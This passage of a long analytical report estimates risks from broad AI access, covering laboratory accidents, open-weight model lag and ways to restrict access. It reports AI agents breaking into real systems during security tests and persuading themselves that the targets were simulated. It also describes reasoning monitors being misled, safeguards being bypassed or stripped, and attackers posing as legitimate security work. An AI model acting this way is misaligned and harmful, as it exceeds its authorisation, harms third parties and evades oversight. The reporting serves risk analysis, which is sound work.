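The low value is hard to defend as a forecast for powerful AI, because it would mean that years of progress gave novices no further help. It is more plausible if Montague is right that only well-resourced actors could test how a new organism spreads, since better advice would not remove that obstacle. The high value would fit if most attempts came from organised groups, or if AI could run a laboratory with little human help. A trial of current models with trained biologists, using harmless biological agents, would narrow the range more than another written test.

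## Estimating the harm done by honest mistakes

A laboratory that releases a dangerous virus by mistake can kill as many people as one that does it on purpose. The estimates of *p* and *u* cover only people who mean to do harm. The risk from everyone else depends on *a*, the yearly chance that one person with access to powerful AI causes an accident that could kill a million people.

### Departures, mistaken instructions and unrecognised dangers

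Suppose a laboratory manager has an AI run the ventilation. If the manager tells the AI to keep the filters on and it switches them off to save power, it has disobeyed. If the manager types the wrong room number and the AI switches off the filters there, it has followed a mistaken instruction. If everyone does everything correctly but the organism in the room is far more contagious than anyone suspects, nobody has recognised the danger.

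Alignment would prevent the departure. It would not by itself prevent the other two, which are both accidents in the sense used here.

We can't tell from the outcome which of them happened, since all three could infect the same people. Großmann compares the problem to negligence law, where courts judge an action by what people could have known at the time.

### The security tests of 2026

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it can break into computer systems. Several used tests built by the firm Irregular, in which a model has to find secret information on a made-up company's network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed on 30 July that three of the company's models had broken into the real systems of three organisations during such tests.

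Other companies had the same problem. In August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Meta had confirmed Irregular's involvement in an incident with one of Meta's models. Google was the last to disclose. Its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, according to *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026). Irregular has confirmed that these breaches and those by OpenAI's models were part of the same issue.

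People made the first errors. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that its engineers chose a company name they believed was fictional and missed a little-known real domain with the same name. Internet access was also on when it should have been off. Anthropic had told its models they had no internet access. It attributes this error to a misunderstanding with Irregular, and OpenAI gave a similar explanation. Anthropic says both firms could have checked the connections and read the logs more carefully. The two affected organisations Anthropic had reached by then hadn't noticed anything either.

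The two firms describe the instructions differently. Irregular says the instructions gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network, and that nothing told the models to go elsewhere. Anthropic says its prompts set no limits on where to look. Both statements can be true, because giving a target's location doesn't forbid looking elsewhere.

Anthropic changed its mind about whether the models thought their targets were real. In July it said they had believed the real systems were part of the exercise, and it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it published a closer study and concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The table gives its September findings on the three models.

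| Model | What it took its target to be | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A real company, which it assumed was part of the exercise | Continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Part of a simulation, according to its own reasoning, despite strong evidence that it wasn't | Continued; harmful software it had published ran on 15 real systems |
| An internal research model | Part of a copy of the entire internet | Stopped when it realised the target was real |

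Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to excuse, because an AI that was trying to do what Anthropic wanted would have stopped. Early in the run, it reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet, and then convinced itself that it was in a simulation. Anthropic's researchers reran the test from several points with stronger signs that the internet was real, and the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies shown the same evidence without the rest of the task were much more likely to interpret it correctly.

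Opus 4.7 came closer to an honest mistake. The real company had the same name as the fictional target, and the model could reach it from the exercise network. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often, but it almost never checked its assumption.

Constantin argues that a model behaving aggressively in what it believes is an exercise is doing what it was asked to do. That is a fair defence of an honestly mistaken model, but it doesn't fit Anthropic's later findings about Mythos 5. The incidents involved both human error and misalignment, so perfect alignment would probably have prevented some of them.

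The July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was a clearer departure from honest mistakes. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats it as a misalignment incident in which OpenAI's agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks.

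Nobody died in any of the Irregular incidents. The most serious effect Anthropic identified in July was access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how often a mistake might kill a million people. But they show that specialists at several companies can overlook the same error for months, since Anthropic later found a fourth incident from January.

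Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations. At that rate, if a billion people each gave an AI one task a year, there could be up to 100,000 incidents a year. The models ran without the safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released versions and says would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. People who ran an open-weight model themselves could be running it without such safeguards all the time.

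### Accidents in biology

Biological accidents are a better guide to a, because a contagious disease can turn a small mistake into millions of deaths.

In 1977 an influenza strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier began spreading again in China and the Soviet Union. Flu viruses mutate constantly, but this one was nearly identical to strains from around 1950, so it had probably been stored in a freezer since then. Most researchers suspect either a laboratory escape or a vaccine trial that went wrong. It killed about 700,000 people, according to a commonly cited estimate.

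In 1979 a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk released anthrax spores, and at least 66 people died. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged air filter and left a note, but that the next shift found no record of this in the logbook and restarted the machinery. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat for more than a decade. Anthrax rarely spreads between people, which kept the death toll down.

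In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mouse populations accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill vaccinated mice. Nielsen says it killed all of them, but the researchers' paper reported only "significant mortality" among immunised mice. Mousepox doesn't infect people, but the experiment matters because competent scientists with a harmless aim made a virus much more dangerous than they had intended.

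The largest and most disputed possible case is Covid-19, which killed at least seven million people. Investigators still disagree about whether it came from an animal market or a laboratory. If it came from a laboratory, an accident of the relevant size has already happened.

### Small rates and many laboratories

In 2014, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Thomas Inglesby estimated laboratory accident rates from American records. High-security laboratories working with dangerous agents had reported four staff infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years, or one every 500 years for a single laboratory. If the agent was a new, highly contagious flu virus, they thought an infected worker might have a 5 to 60 percent chance of starting a pandemic. After rounding, they put the risk of a pandemic at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 per laboratory per year.

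One such laboratory might never have a serious accident. But even at the lower rate, a thousand of them would cause a pandemic every ten years on average, and ten thousand would cause one a year.

Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist who did this kind of work, objected that general records were a poor guide to a laboratory with his precautions. He calculated that a pandemic from his research would take billions of years to occur. His precautions should lower the estimate, but a risk that low assumes almost no chance of mistakes that nobody thought to include. The 1979 release came from a plant that was equipped with a filter, and it happened because one shift missed another's note.

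Wide access to powerful AI would probably lead more people to do such work, and many newcomers would have neither Fouchier's equipment nor his experience. AI is already part of this research. Bettelheim and Owens report that in August 2026 a Stanford team announced it had used generative AI to design a synthetic virus. They also cite researchers at several universities who warn that developers often release new biological AI models without basic safety assessments. A user of such a model might be able to design something without understanding what it could do.

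On the other hand, most people with access to AI will never work with viruses. The risk grows with the number of people who do dangerous work, which could increase much more slowly than the number of users.

### The unilateralist's curse

Some accidents happen because one group goes ahead with a project that others have considered and rejected. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg analysed this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). If any one group can carry out a project alone, the group most optimistic about it effectively decides whether it goes ahead.

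Suppose a project is in fact dangerous, and 20 well-meaning groups each assess it. Each has a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

The chance that the project goes ahead would be 23 percent with five groups and over 99 percent with a hundred. A single group's mistake is enough, so this can happen even if no group is reckless or worse at judging risk than the others.

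Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that groups in this position should defer to one another. If the 20 groups voted and went ahead only with a majority, the chance of a wrong decision would fall below one in a billion. However, a majority can also block a good project that only a few people understand. The rule also fails if one group ignores it, which becomes more likely as more people gain the ability to act alone.

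In practice, the groups' errors would not be independent, because the groups read the same journals and something like the mousepox result could surprise all of them. If all 20 made the same judgement, the chance that any group went ahead would drop to 5 percent, but if one did, all 20 would. Consulting the same AI would make their judgements more alike, so the risk would depend heavily on how good its advice is.

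### Would an aligned AI warn its user?

Almost nobody wants to start a pandemic. An AI trying to do what its user wanted would therefore point out the danger of starting one by accident, and powerful AI would know more about that danger than the user. This is the best reason to expect a low value of a.

AI checking would work well for dangers that somebody already understands. An AI that kept the logbook at Sverdlovsk would have noticed the missing filter. AI might even have helped with the mousepox virus. Arno Müllbacher and Mario Lobigs wrote to the journal that earlier research had made the result predictable, and an AI could have read all that research before the experiment began. Many accidents happen because someone is tired, skips a check or hasn't read the right paper, and powerful AI could prevent a large share of them.

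An aligned AI would not prevent an honest mistake if it shared its user's ignorance. An AI trained only on what the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew could have misjudged its yield just as badly. A more capable system might at least recognise how uncertain it was and suggest a small test first, but if the test required making a new organism, making it may be the dangerous step. Powerful AI would also take people into areas of science where there have been no accidents to learn from, so unrecognised dangers could account for a growing share of the harm from mistakes even as ordinary slips became rarer.

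Having a second AI check the first might not help. Anthropic tested whether its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after a run, would have caught the break-ins. The monitors missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that everything was a simulation. Other monitors, which block actions while a model is working, reliably caught this behaviour.

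A warning also needs someone to receive it. Each run in Anthropic's incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, with no person taking part. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, found that it couldn't, and then broke into other organisations' systems. A better-aligned model would not have broken in, but it would still have had nobody to tell about the problem. As people give AI longer tasks, they will be present for less of the work.

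People also sometimes ignore warnings. In 1978 inspectors from the World Health Organization told the University of Birmingham that its smallpox laboratory did not meet the required standards. Work continued, and that summer Janet Parker, a photographer who worked on the floor above, caught smallpox and died. An AI that serves its user has to let the user decide, and a user who has spent years on a project or fears that a rival will finish first has reasons to disagree with its warning. If 20 groups received a correct warning and each had a 5 percent chance of ignoring it, the chance that at least one went ahead would again be 64 percent.

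An AI could instead refuse to help. Anthropic's existing limits on biology questions presumably prevent some honest mistakes as well as misuse. But when users can remove the refusals, the most confident users are likely to do so, and they are also the most likely to be wrong about the danger.

Some evidence suggests that models are getting more careful. When Anthropic simulated part of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real world because, before acting, the newer models always said, correctly in this case, that they were in a simulation.

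### A range for a

Nobody has confirmed an accident in the past fifty years that quickly killed a million people. The 1977 flu came close, and Covid-19 may have been one. The world's population averaged about 6.2 billion over that period, so counting one such accident gives a rate of about 1 in 300 billion per person per year. This leaves out slow harms such as asbestos and leaded petrol, which Nielsen mentions as problems societies have struggled with. Leaded petrol may well have killed millions, but over decades, which gave governments time to ban it.

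To estimate a, we adjust that rate upward because dangerous work will probably become more common, and downward because warnings from AI will prevent some accidents.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous work per person, compared with the past fifty years | 3 times | 30 times | 1,000 times |
| Share of accidents that warnings from AI prevent | 90% | 50% | None |
| **a, per person and year** | **1 in 1 trillion** | **1 in 20 billion** | **1 in 300 million** |
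| Average wait if a million people have access | 1 million years | 20,000 years | 300 years |
| Average wait if a billion people have access | 1,000 years | 20 years | Under 4 months |

The adjustments are guesses. The low value makes sense if biology remains difficult and expensive even with AI, and most dangerous work stays in professional laboratories whose staff listen to warnings. The high value would require something like home laboratories in which AI does most of the work, and users who ignore its warnings or ask about things it doesn't understand either. The starting rate could also be too low, because it leaves out accidents that public health measures contained. In 2004, for example, the SARS virus escaped from a Beijing laboratory and infected nine people before officials stopped it.

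At the middle values, a billion people with access would cause an accident of this size every 20 years, whereas deliberate attempts would produce a working weapon only once a century. An accident would probably be less likely than a deliberate attack to end humanity's prospects, since nobody would have chosen the disease or the place of release to kill as many people as possible. But if x were 1 in 500 for accidents too, they would add an existential risk of about 1 in 10,000 a year, ten times the near-zero limit. Defences would have to stop nine out of ten accidents to bring the risk down to that limit.

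## Estimating how soon dangerous capability reaches everyone

The waits calculated so far assume that a million or a billion people already have unchecked access to powerful AI. But when a developer finishes a new model, N is close to zero, because only its staff and perhaps a few partners can use it. N rises as that model, or an equally good one, becomes easier to get.

The path from a new model to serious harm has six stages:

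1. A developer finishes one of the most capable models in existence and restricts it to selected users.
2. A company lets the public use a model of the same class on its own servers, with safeguards.
3. Some developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model.
4. Running such a model becomes cheap enough for ordinary people.
5. Someone attempts an attack with it.
6. The attempt causes harm.

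An attacker doesn't have to wait for every stage. Someone who stole the weights of a restricted model could skip the second and third stages, and someone who can get past the safeguards on a public model doesn't need an open-weight model.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Publication of a model's weights matters most for N, because it ends the developer's control over who uses the model and for what. It is also the easiest stage to put a date on, since researchers can give open and closed models the same tests. The lag is the time between the release of a closed model and the release of an open-weight model that does equally well on those tests.

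*Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the AI research organisation Epoch AI, puts the average lag of open-weight models at around three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026. Both figures are for overall ability. The May gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, a difference Epoch AI compares to that between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking in July 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did as well on short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI's internal tests in 2025 had shown a lag of 6 to 10 months. The US government's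 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested GLM-5.2 and judged it similar in hacking to a closed model from February 2026, four months older, and similar overall to one from December 2025, six months older.

The newest estimate is from October 2026. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

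| What researchers compared | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Overall ability (Epoch AI) | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Overall ability (CAISI) | July 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking (CAISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking (AISI) | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking (Barry) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures agree fairly well, given that the researchers used different tests. They don't show whether the lag is shrinking. It shrank on AISI's tests, but the October figure comes from a different index and can't be compared directly with AISI's results.

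None of them measures biology, which matters most for x. AISI says its results don't support inferences about other capabilities. A developer could leave dangerous biological research out of a model's training data, which would lengthen the lag in biology without affecting the lag in hacking. But an open-weight developer that didn't do this might catch up in biology as quickly as in anything else.

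A constant lag would also matter more if progress accelerated. If AI compressed a century of research into five years, a four-month lag would equal almost seven years of research at the old pace. People with the best closed models would then have a much larger advantage over people with open ones while the lag lasted.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. N is therefore unlikely to fall much, even if it stops growing.

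### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) describes it as the first AI model that could build sophisticated, working attacks on software without human help. Anthropic therefore gave it only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

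The second stage began two months later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the public counterpart of Claude Mythos 5, with strict safeguards on biology, chemistry and hacking. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, says someone got past those safeguards within two days. Anthropic took the model offline within days of its release, after a US government order. By November a successor, Claude Fable 5.2, was widely available.

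If AISI's lag of four to seven months held, an open-weight equal of Mythos Preview was due between August and November. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls. Z.ai released the weights before the end of August, four to five months after Mythos Preview.

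Whether GLM-5.3 equals Mythos Preview depends on the test. Fasano and colleagues, who work for Anthropic, write that models like Mythos Preview "have now arrived". *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on a set of flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser, compared with 56 of 410 for Mythos Preview. That difference could easily be due to chance. On another of Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4 of 100 tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6, from February, had failed every time.

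Anthropic competes with Z.ai and sells access to closed models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion. Other evaluations are less favorable to GLM-5.3. Barry estimates that it matches the closed models of early 2026, which predate Mythos Preview. In Irregular's tests, it completed three of thirteen attack scenarios at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the firm had seen closed models begin similar progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

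Irregular also found a reason to distrust some of the scores. In about 80 percent of the successful runs examined, code that GLM-5.3 had memorized during training helped it find flaws that testers had planted in public code. A real attacker wouldn't always have that advantage. Closed models also draw on memorized code, so we can't tell from this whether the true lag is longer or shorter than the measured one.

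GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos Preview in at least one difficult skill at the very start of the predicted period, but probably not in everything. GLM-5.3 also shows how suddenly an open-weight model can catch up. In July the American and British institutes had tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model, on 41 tasks. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20 tasks. The same article says that Z.ai had set out to build a better coding agent, but the gain in hacking was only partly a by-product, because the company deliberately added training that rewarded it.

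The closed models had improved again. In the Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper predicts, based on open-weight models lagging closed ones by about six months, that an open-weight model might match the hacking ability of Mythos 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by around Christmas.

### What slows the spread after publication

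Safeguards will do little to slow the spread of dangerous capability. Casper says removing them from an open-weight model costs a few thousand dollars at most, and RAND also found in 2026 that removing them is cheap. Most users don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because others share the altered copies. In late September, Hugging Face hosted more than 29,000 collections of files advertised as models without safeguards, according to a count by the non-profit Tech Against Terrorism reported in CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

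That count isn't an estimate of N. Many of the models may be small or old, and weak models would add nothing to the danger even if there were thousands of copies. The count also doesn't measure how many people each copy reaches, and one altered copy of a powerful model could serve millions.

Hardware is a bigger obstacle. GLM-5.2 has 753 billion parameters, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*. If each takes up one byte, the model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory, more than twenty times what a top consumer graphics card has. Storing the parameters less precisely would reduce the memory needed, but not enough to run the model on an ordinary home computer. GLM-5.3 also takes enormous computing power to run at a useful level, according to Ahmed (2026) in *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

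People can rent that power, however. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro (a less capable open-weight model), and roughly $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built a working attack on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 of computing. Hardly any serious criminals would be excluded by such prices, though many curious people would be.

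Whether people rent or own the computer still matters for N. A company that rents out computers could notice what a customer is doing, or the police could ask it to look, but nobody can check what a model does on a computer at home. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If that held for Mythos Preview, home computers would be able to run an equally capable model by April 2027. The trend might not hold for every skill, because small models may lack the specialised knowledge that larger ones retain.

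The user's skill is another limit. The 2025 laboratory trial showed that a novice with a good model may still fail at the practical work. Models that could watch someone work would help more, and this ability is spreading too. On Epoch AI's test of whether models understand photographs of half-built furniture, the best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, with open-weight models about seven months behind. Assembling furniture is very different from virology, but coaching someone through a procedure would require the same kind of vision.

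The last obstacle is physical, and it affects biology far more than hacking. An AI can do nearly all of a cyberattack itself, at the speed of a computer. In one of Anthropic's experiments, reported by Kumari, a smaller version of GLM-5.3 took eight hours to turn two known flaws into a working attack, with 20 minutes of human attention. Participants in the laboratory trial had eight weeks for a few basic tasks, and a biological attacker would have much more to do. Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, and its attack on the Tokyo subway still came about five years after its election defeat.

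Hacking will therefore probably cause trouble first, but it is also one of the routes least likely to end civilisation.

### How soon people use what they can get

Some attackers act within months of getting a new tool. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group, which it believed was backed by the Chinese state, using its coding tool Claude Code against about thirty organisations around the world. A few of the break-ins succeeded. In November Anthropic described the campaign as the first reported case of cyber-espionage run largely by AI. It estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at a handful of decisions. It also said that Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work.

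Claude Code had been generally available for only about four months. The attackers didn't need an open-weight model, because they got the model hosted on Anthropic's servers to help by pretending to do legitimate security work. But they were well-organised professionals who wanted information, so we can learn little from their speed about people who want to kill on a large scale.

Terrorists' use of AI is a closer comparison. Homeland Security News Wire's *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* describes interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They said the group had been using leading AI systems since 2023, soon after chatbots became popular, for purposes including planning, weapons and avoiding detection. According to the article, these uses have not yet led to a mass-casualty attack.

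In November 2026, investigators at the US Government Accountability Office got four leading chatbots, all closed, to produce viable plans for terrorist attacks, according to the same article. N is therefore above zero even at the second stage. But a viable plan for a bombing is much easier to produce than a weapon that could kill a million people, and models may have stronger safeguards on the information needed for such a weapon.

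Terrorists don't always adopt the most destructive technology they can. According to the Combating Terrorism Center, they have historically preferred things that are cheap, reliable and easy to adapt, and many of the threats people expect from AI remain hypothetical. Alfred Nobel patented dynamite in 1867, but Irish republicans didn't begin their dynamite campaign in Britain until 1881. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, the Washington think tank CSIS similarly expects AI's effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

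This is reassuring about the next few years, since groups that already have guns and explosives can achieve a lot without a new disease. It is less reassuring about someone like the cultist, who wants to kill nearly everyone. Guns and explosives can't do that, so he would have to wait for a weapon that could.

*A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee, Weinstock et al., 2026), a Harvard Belfer Center paper, works backward from an imagined first large attack to the mistakes by developers, distributors and governments that could have led to it. It ends with two hypothetical scenarios and nine predictions about a cyber, biological or chemical attack, each specific enough for events to prove it wrong.

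Casper told the Harvard Gazette that the attack would probably involve either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards. He thinks the risk is credible "within months, or a year or two, if not now". He is less certain about biology and chemistry, because there is less public research and there has been no major incident.

His forecast is for the first major attack, not a catastrophe. The paper counts an attack as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A catastrophe in this report kills at least 1 million people. The first major attack would show that someone had the will and enough help to do considerable harm, but a catastrophe might not follow for decades, or at all.

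### A fast and a slow timeline

The two timelines below illustrate how N might grow from the time a developer finishes the first model that could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon. They are not forecasts. In the first two rows, N counts only the people who can use the model without its safeguards or get past them.

| Stage | Fast: time since the start | Fast: N | Slow: time since the start | Slow: N |
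|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted to selected users | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |
| Public, with safeguards | 2 months | 10,000 | 1 year | 1,000 |
| Open-weight equal | 4 months | 1 million | 3 years | 100,000 |
| Cheap to run | 1 year | 1 billion | 10 years | 100 million |
| First attempt at mass killing, on average | 2 years | 1 billion | 20 years | 100 million |
| Harm from that attempt, if it works | 3 years | 1 billion | 25 years | 100 million |

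The fast timeline takes its first dates from Mythos Preview and the shortest recent lags, and its one-year figure from Epoch AI's finding about consumer hardware. It assumes that biological capabilities spread as quickly as hacking capabilities have. The slow timeline assumes that developers keep dangerous biological capabilities out of open-weight models for several years and that a sufficiently capable model remains too large for home computers for a decade. The values of N are guesses. Reaching a billion people, about one in eight worldwide, would require the model to run on equipment that many households own.

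The dates of the first attempts are based on the middle value of p, which gives one attempt a year in the fast timeline and one every ten years in the slow timeline. At the high value, attempts would start within days or weeks of the model becoming cheap to run. The last row allows one year for the work in the fast timeline and five years, as long as Aum took, in the slow timeline.

Most attempts would fail. In the fast timeline, once the model was cheap to run, the average wait would be 100 years for a working weapon and 20 years for an accident, as calculated earlier for a billion people at the middle values. In the slow timeline, the waits would be 1,000 and 200 years.

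Over a century, how large N eventually becomes matters much more than when it reaches that size. In the fast timeline, people would have about 99 billion person-years of unchecked access in the first hundred years, about eleven times as many as in the slow one. Nearly all of that difference comes from the fast timeline giving access to a billion people rather than a hundred million. If the same billion people got access in year 10 instead of year 1, the total would fall by only 9 percent.

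A nine-year delay would therefore do little by itself to bring the century's risk near zero. It could do much more if people used the time to build defences that stopped most later attacks and accidents, or if the cause of the delay also kept N permanently lower.

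## Judging whether access can be kept narrow, and at what cost

Cutting N, the number of people with access, from a billion to a million would cut the yearly risk from misuse and accidents a thousandfold for as long as the limit lasted. Developers and governments could try to keep N small in at least five ways, listed here from mildest to most severe.

| Way of limiting access | Who must cooperate | How long it could hold | What would show that it had failed |
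|---|---|---|---|
| Account checks and tiered access | The developer | Months, until someone publishes an equally capable model | People the developer turns away get the same help elsewhere |
| Withholding weights | Every developer that could build such a model | Until one of them publishes, or a thief does | An open-weight model gives novices serious help with a weapon |
| Controls on chips | Chip makers and the states that regulate them | A few years for any given capability | A handful of chips can do what once took a large data centre |
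| A treaty that halts development | The United States and China, then nearly every other state | Perhaps decades | A secret project, or steady progress below the permitted limits |
| A single dominant AI | Only its controllers, once it is strong enough | Possibly for ever | A rival builds its own, or the controllers turn on everyone else |

### Account checks and tiered access

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can decide what each customer may do with it. When OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the public version refused advanced hacking requests. Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full hacking abilities. OpenAI could impose these limits without anyone else's agreement.

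Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, recommend a similar system for biology. A virologist who proved who she was and why she needed help would get answers that a new, anonymous account would not. The company could also cut off customers who kept trying to get past the safeguards, so each new attempt would require another false identity. They expect any one safeguard to fail sometimes and recommend several layers. If four layers each stopped 90 percent of attackers independently, only 1 in 10,000 would get through. But the layers may not be independent, because someone with convincing credentials as a vaccine researcher might pass several at once.

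Restricting access hinders some honest users. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), after the July break-in the company's staff first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events with leading closed models. Fortune (2026) identifies these as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The providers' filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. The staff switched to the open-weight GLM-5.2 and finished in hours what would usually take days. Because they ran it on their own hardware, no passwords or other data from the attack had to leave the company.

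CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* gives this as an example of how open weights can be useful. It is a good example, but Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safety measures on hosted models, and advised defenders to have a suitable model ready before an attack. A security team investigating its own servers is the sort of customer that tiered access is meant to serve. The case therefore counts more against filters that treat everyone alike than against tiers, provided that a company can get approved before it needs access.

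### The dispute over open weights

A single developer can end tiered access by publishing an equally capable model. Suppose ten developers could build such a model, and each has a 10 percent chance of publishing it in any year. If they decide independently, the chance that none of them publishes is 35 percent over one year and 4 percent over three.

In July 2026 governments and companies began to argue openly about whether to restrict the publication of model weights. Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through *distillation* (training one model on another's outputs).

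On 24 July a group of technology companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). CBS News reports more than 70 signatories, and Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gives 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend although they mostly sell closed models, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Anthropic did not sign.

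Much of the letter makes an economic argument, that companies that can download a model pay less, keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers can't control a published model and altered copies are hard to trace. But they say that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that outside researchers can find and fix flaws in open models. They add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them means the failure of any one would affect everyone. The Hugging Face break-in supports that last argument, since the attackers were OpenAI's own agents and withholding weights didn't stop them.

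The letter never mentions biology. The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms", which is reasonable for fraud or ordinary hacking, where society can learn from the first hundred cases. For a pandemic that kills millions, that standard would delay protections until after the catastrophe. Many of the signatories also sell chips, computing power or services that people use to run open models, so they stand to gain from the policy they recommend.

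Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published three days later, is milder than its reputation. He says that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argues that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not reduce misuse, because terrorists are unlikely to operate through legitimate American businesses. He is more worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, and notes that such a government might never publish its best model.

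He proposes three measures instead:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling
- stop distillation on an industrial scale
- require safety tests of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release

He agrees with the signatories about cost and competition but disagrees that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop or that wide access necessarily favours defenders. In biology, he fears that AI could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defending against it would take years even in the best case.

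Amodei wants tests to decide such questions, but he doesn't say what would happen to a model that failed. Forbidding its developer to publish the weights would be a ban on one dangerous model, and the signatories would have to decide whether that ban was "premature". Pre-release tests can measure how much a model helps someone make a pathogen, but they can't settle the disagreement over whether defenders would gain more, because that depends on things outside the model, such as how fast factories can make vaccines. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to work, which requires China's agreement. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation on biological weapons because it would also be a victim of an attack.

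Even if no developer publishes its model's weights, someone could steal them. Hendrycks and colleagues think it implausible that American companies could keep out a rival superpower without crippling themselves, partly because so many of the companies' researchers are foreign nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues would concentrate on stopping terrorists and employees who believe that everyone should have the technology. This is the right priority for reducing the risk from small groups, because a state that stole a model would have reasons to keep it secret, whereas an employee who published it would raise N everywhere at once.

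### Chips, nonproliferation and the adaptation buffer

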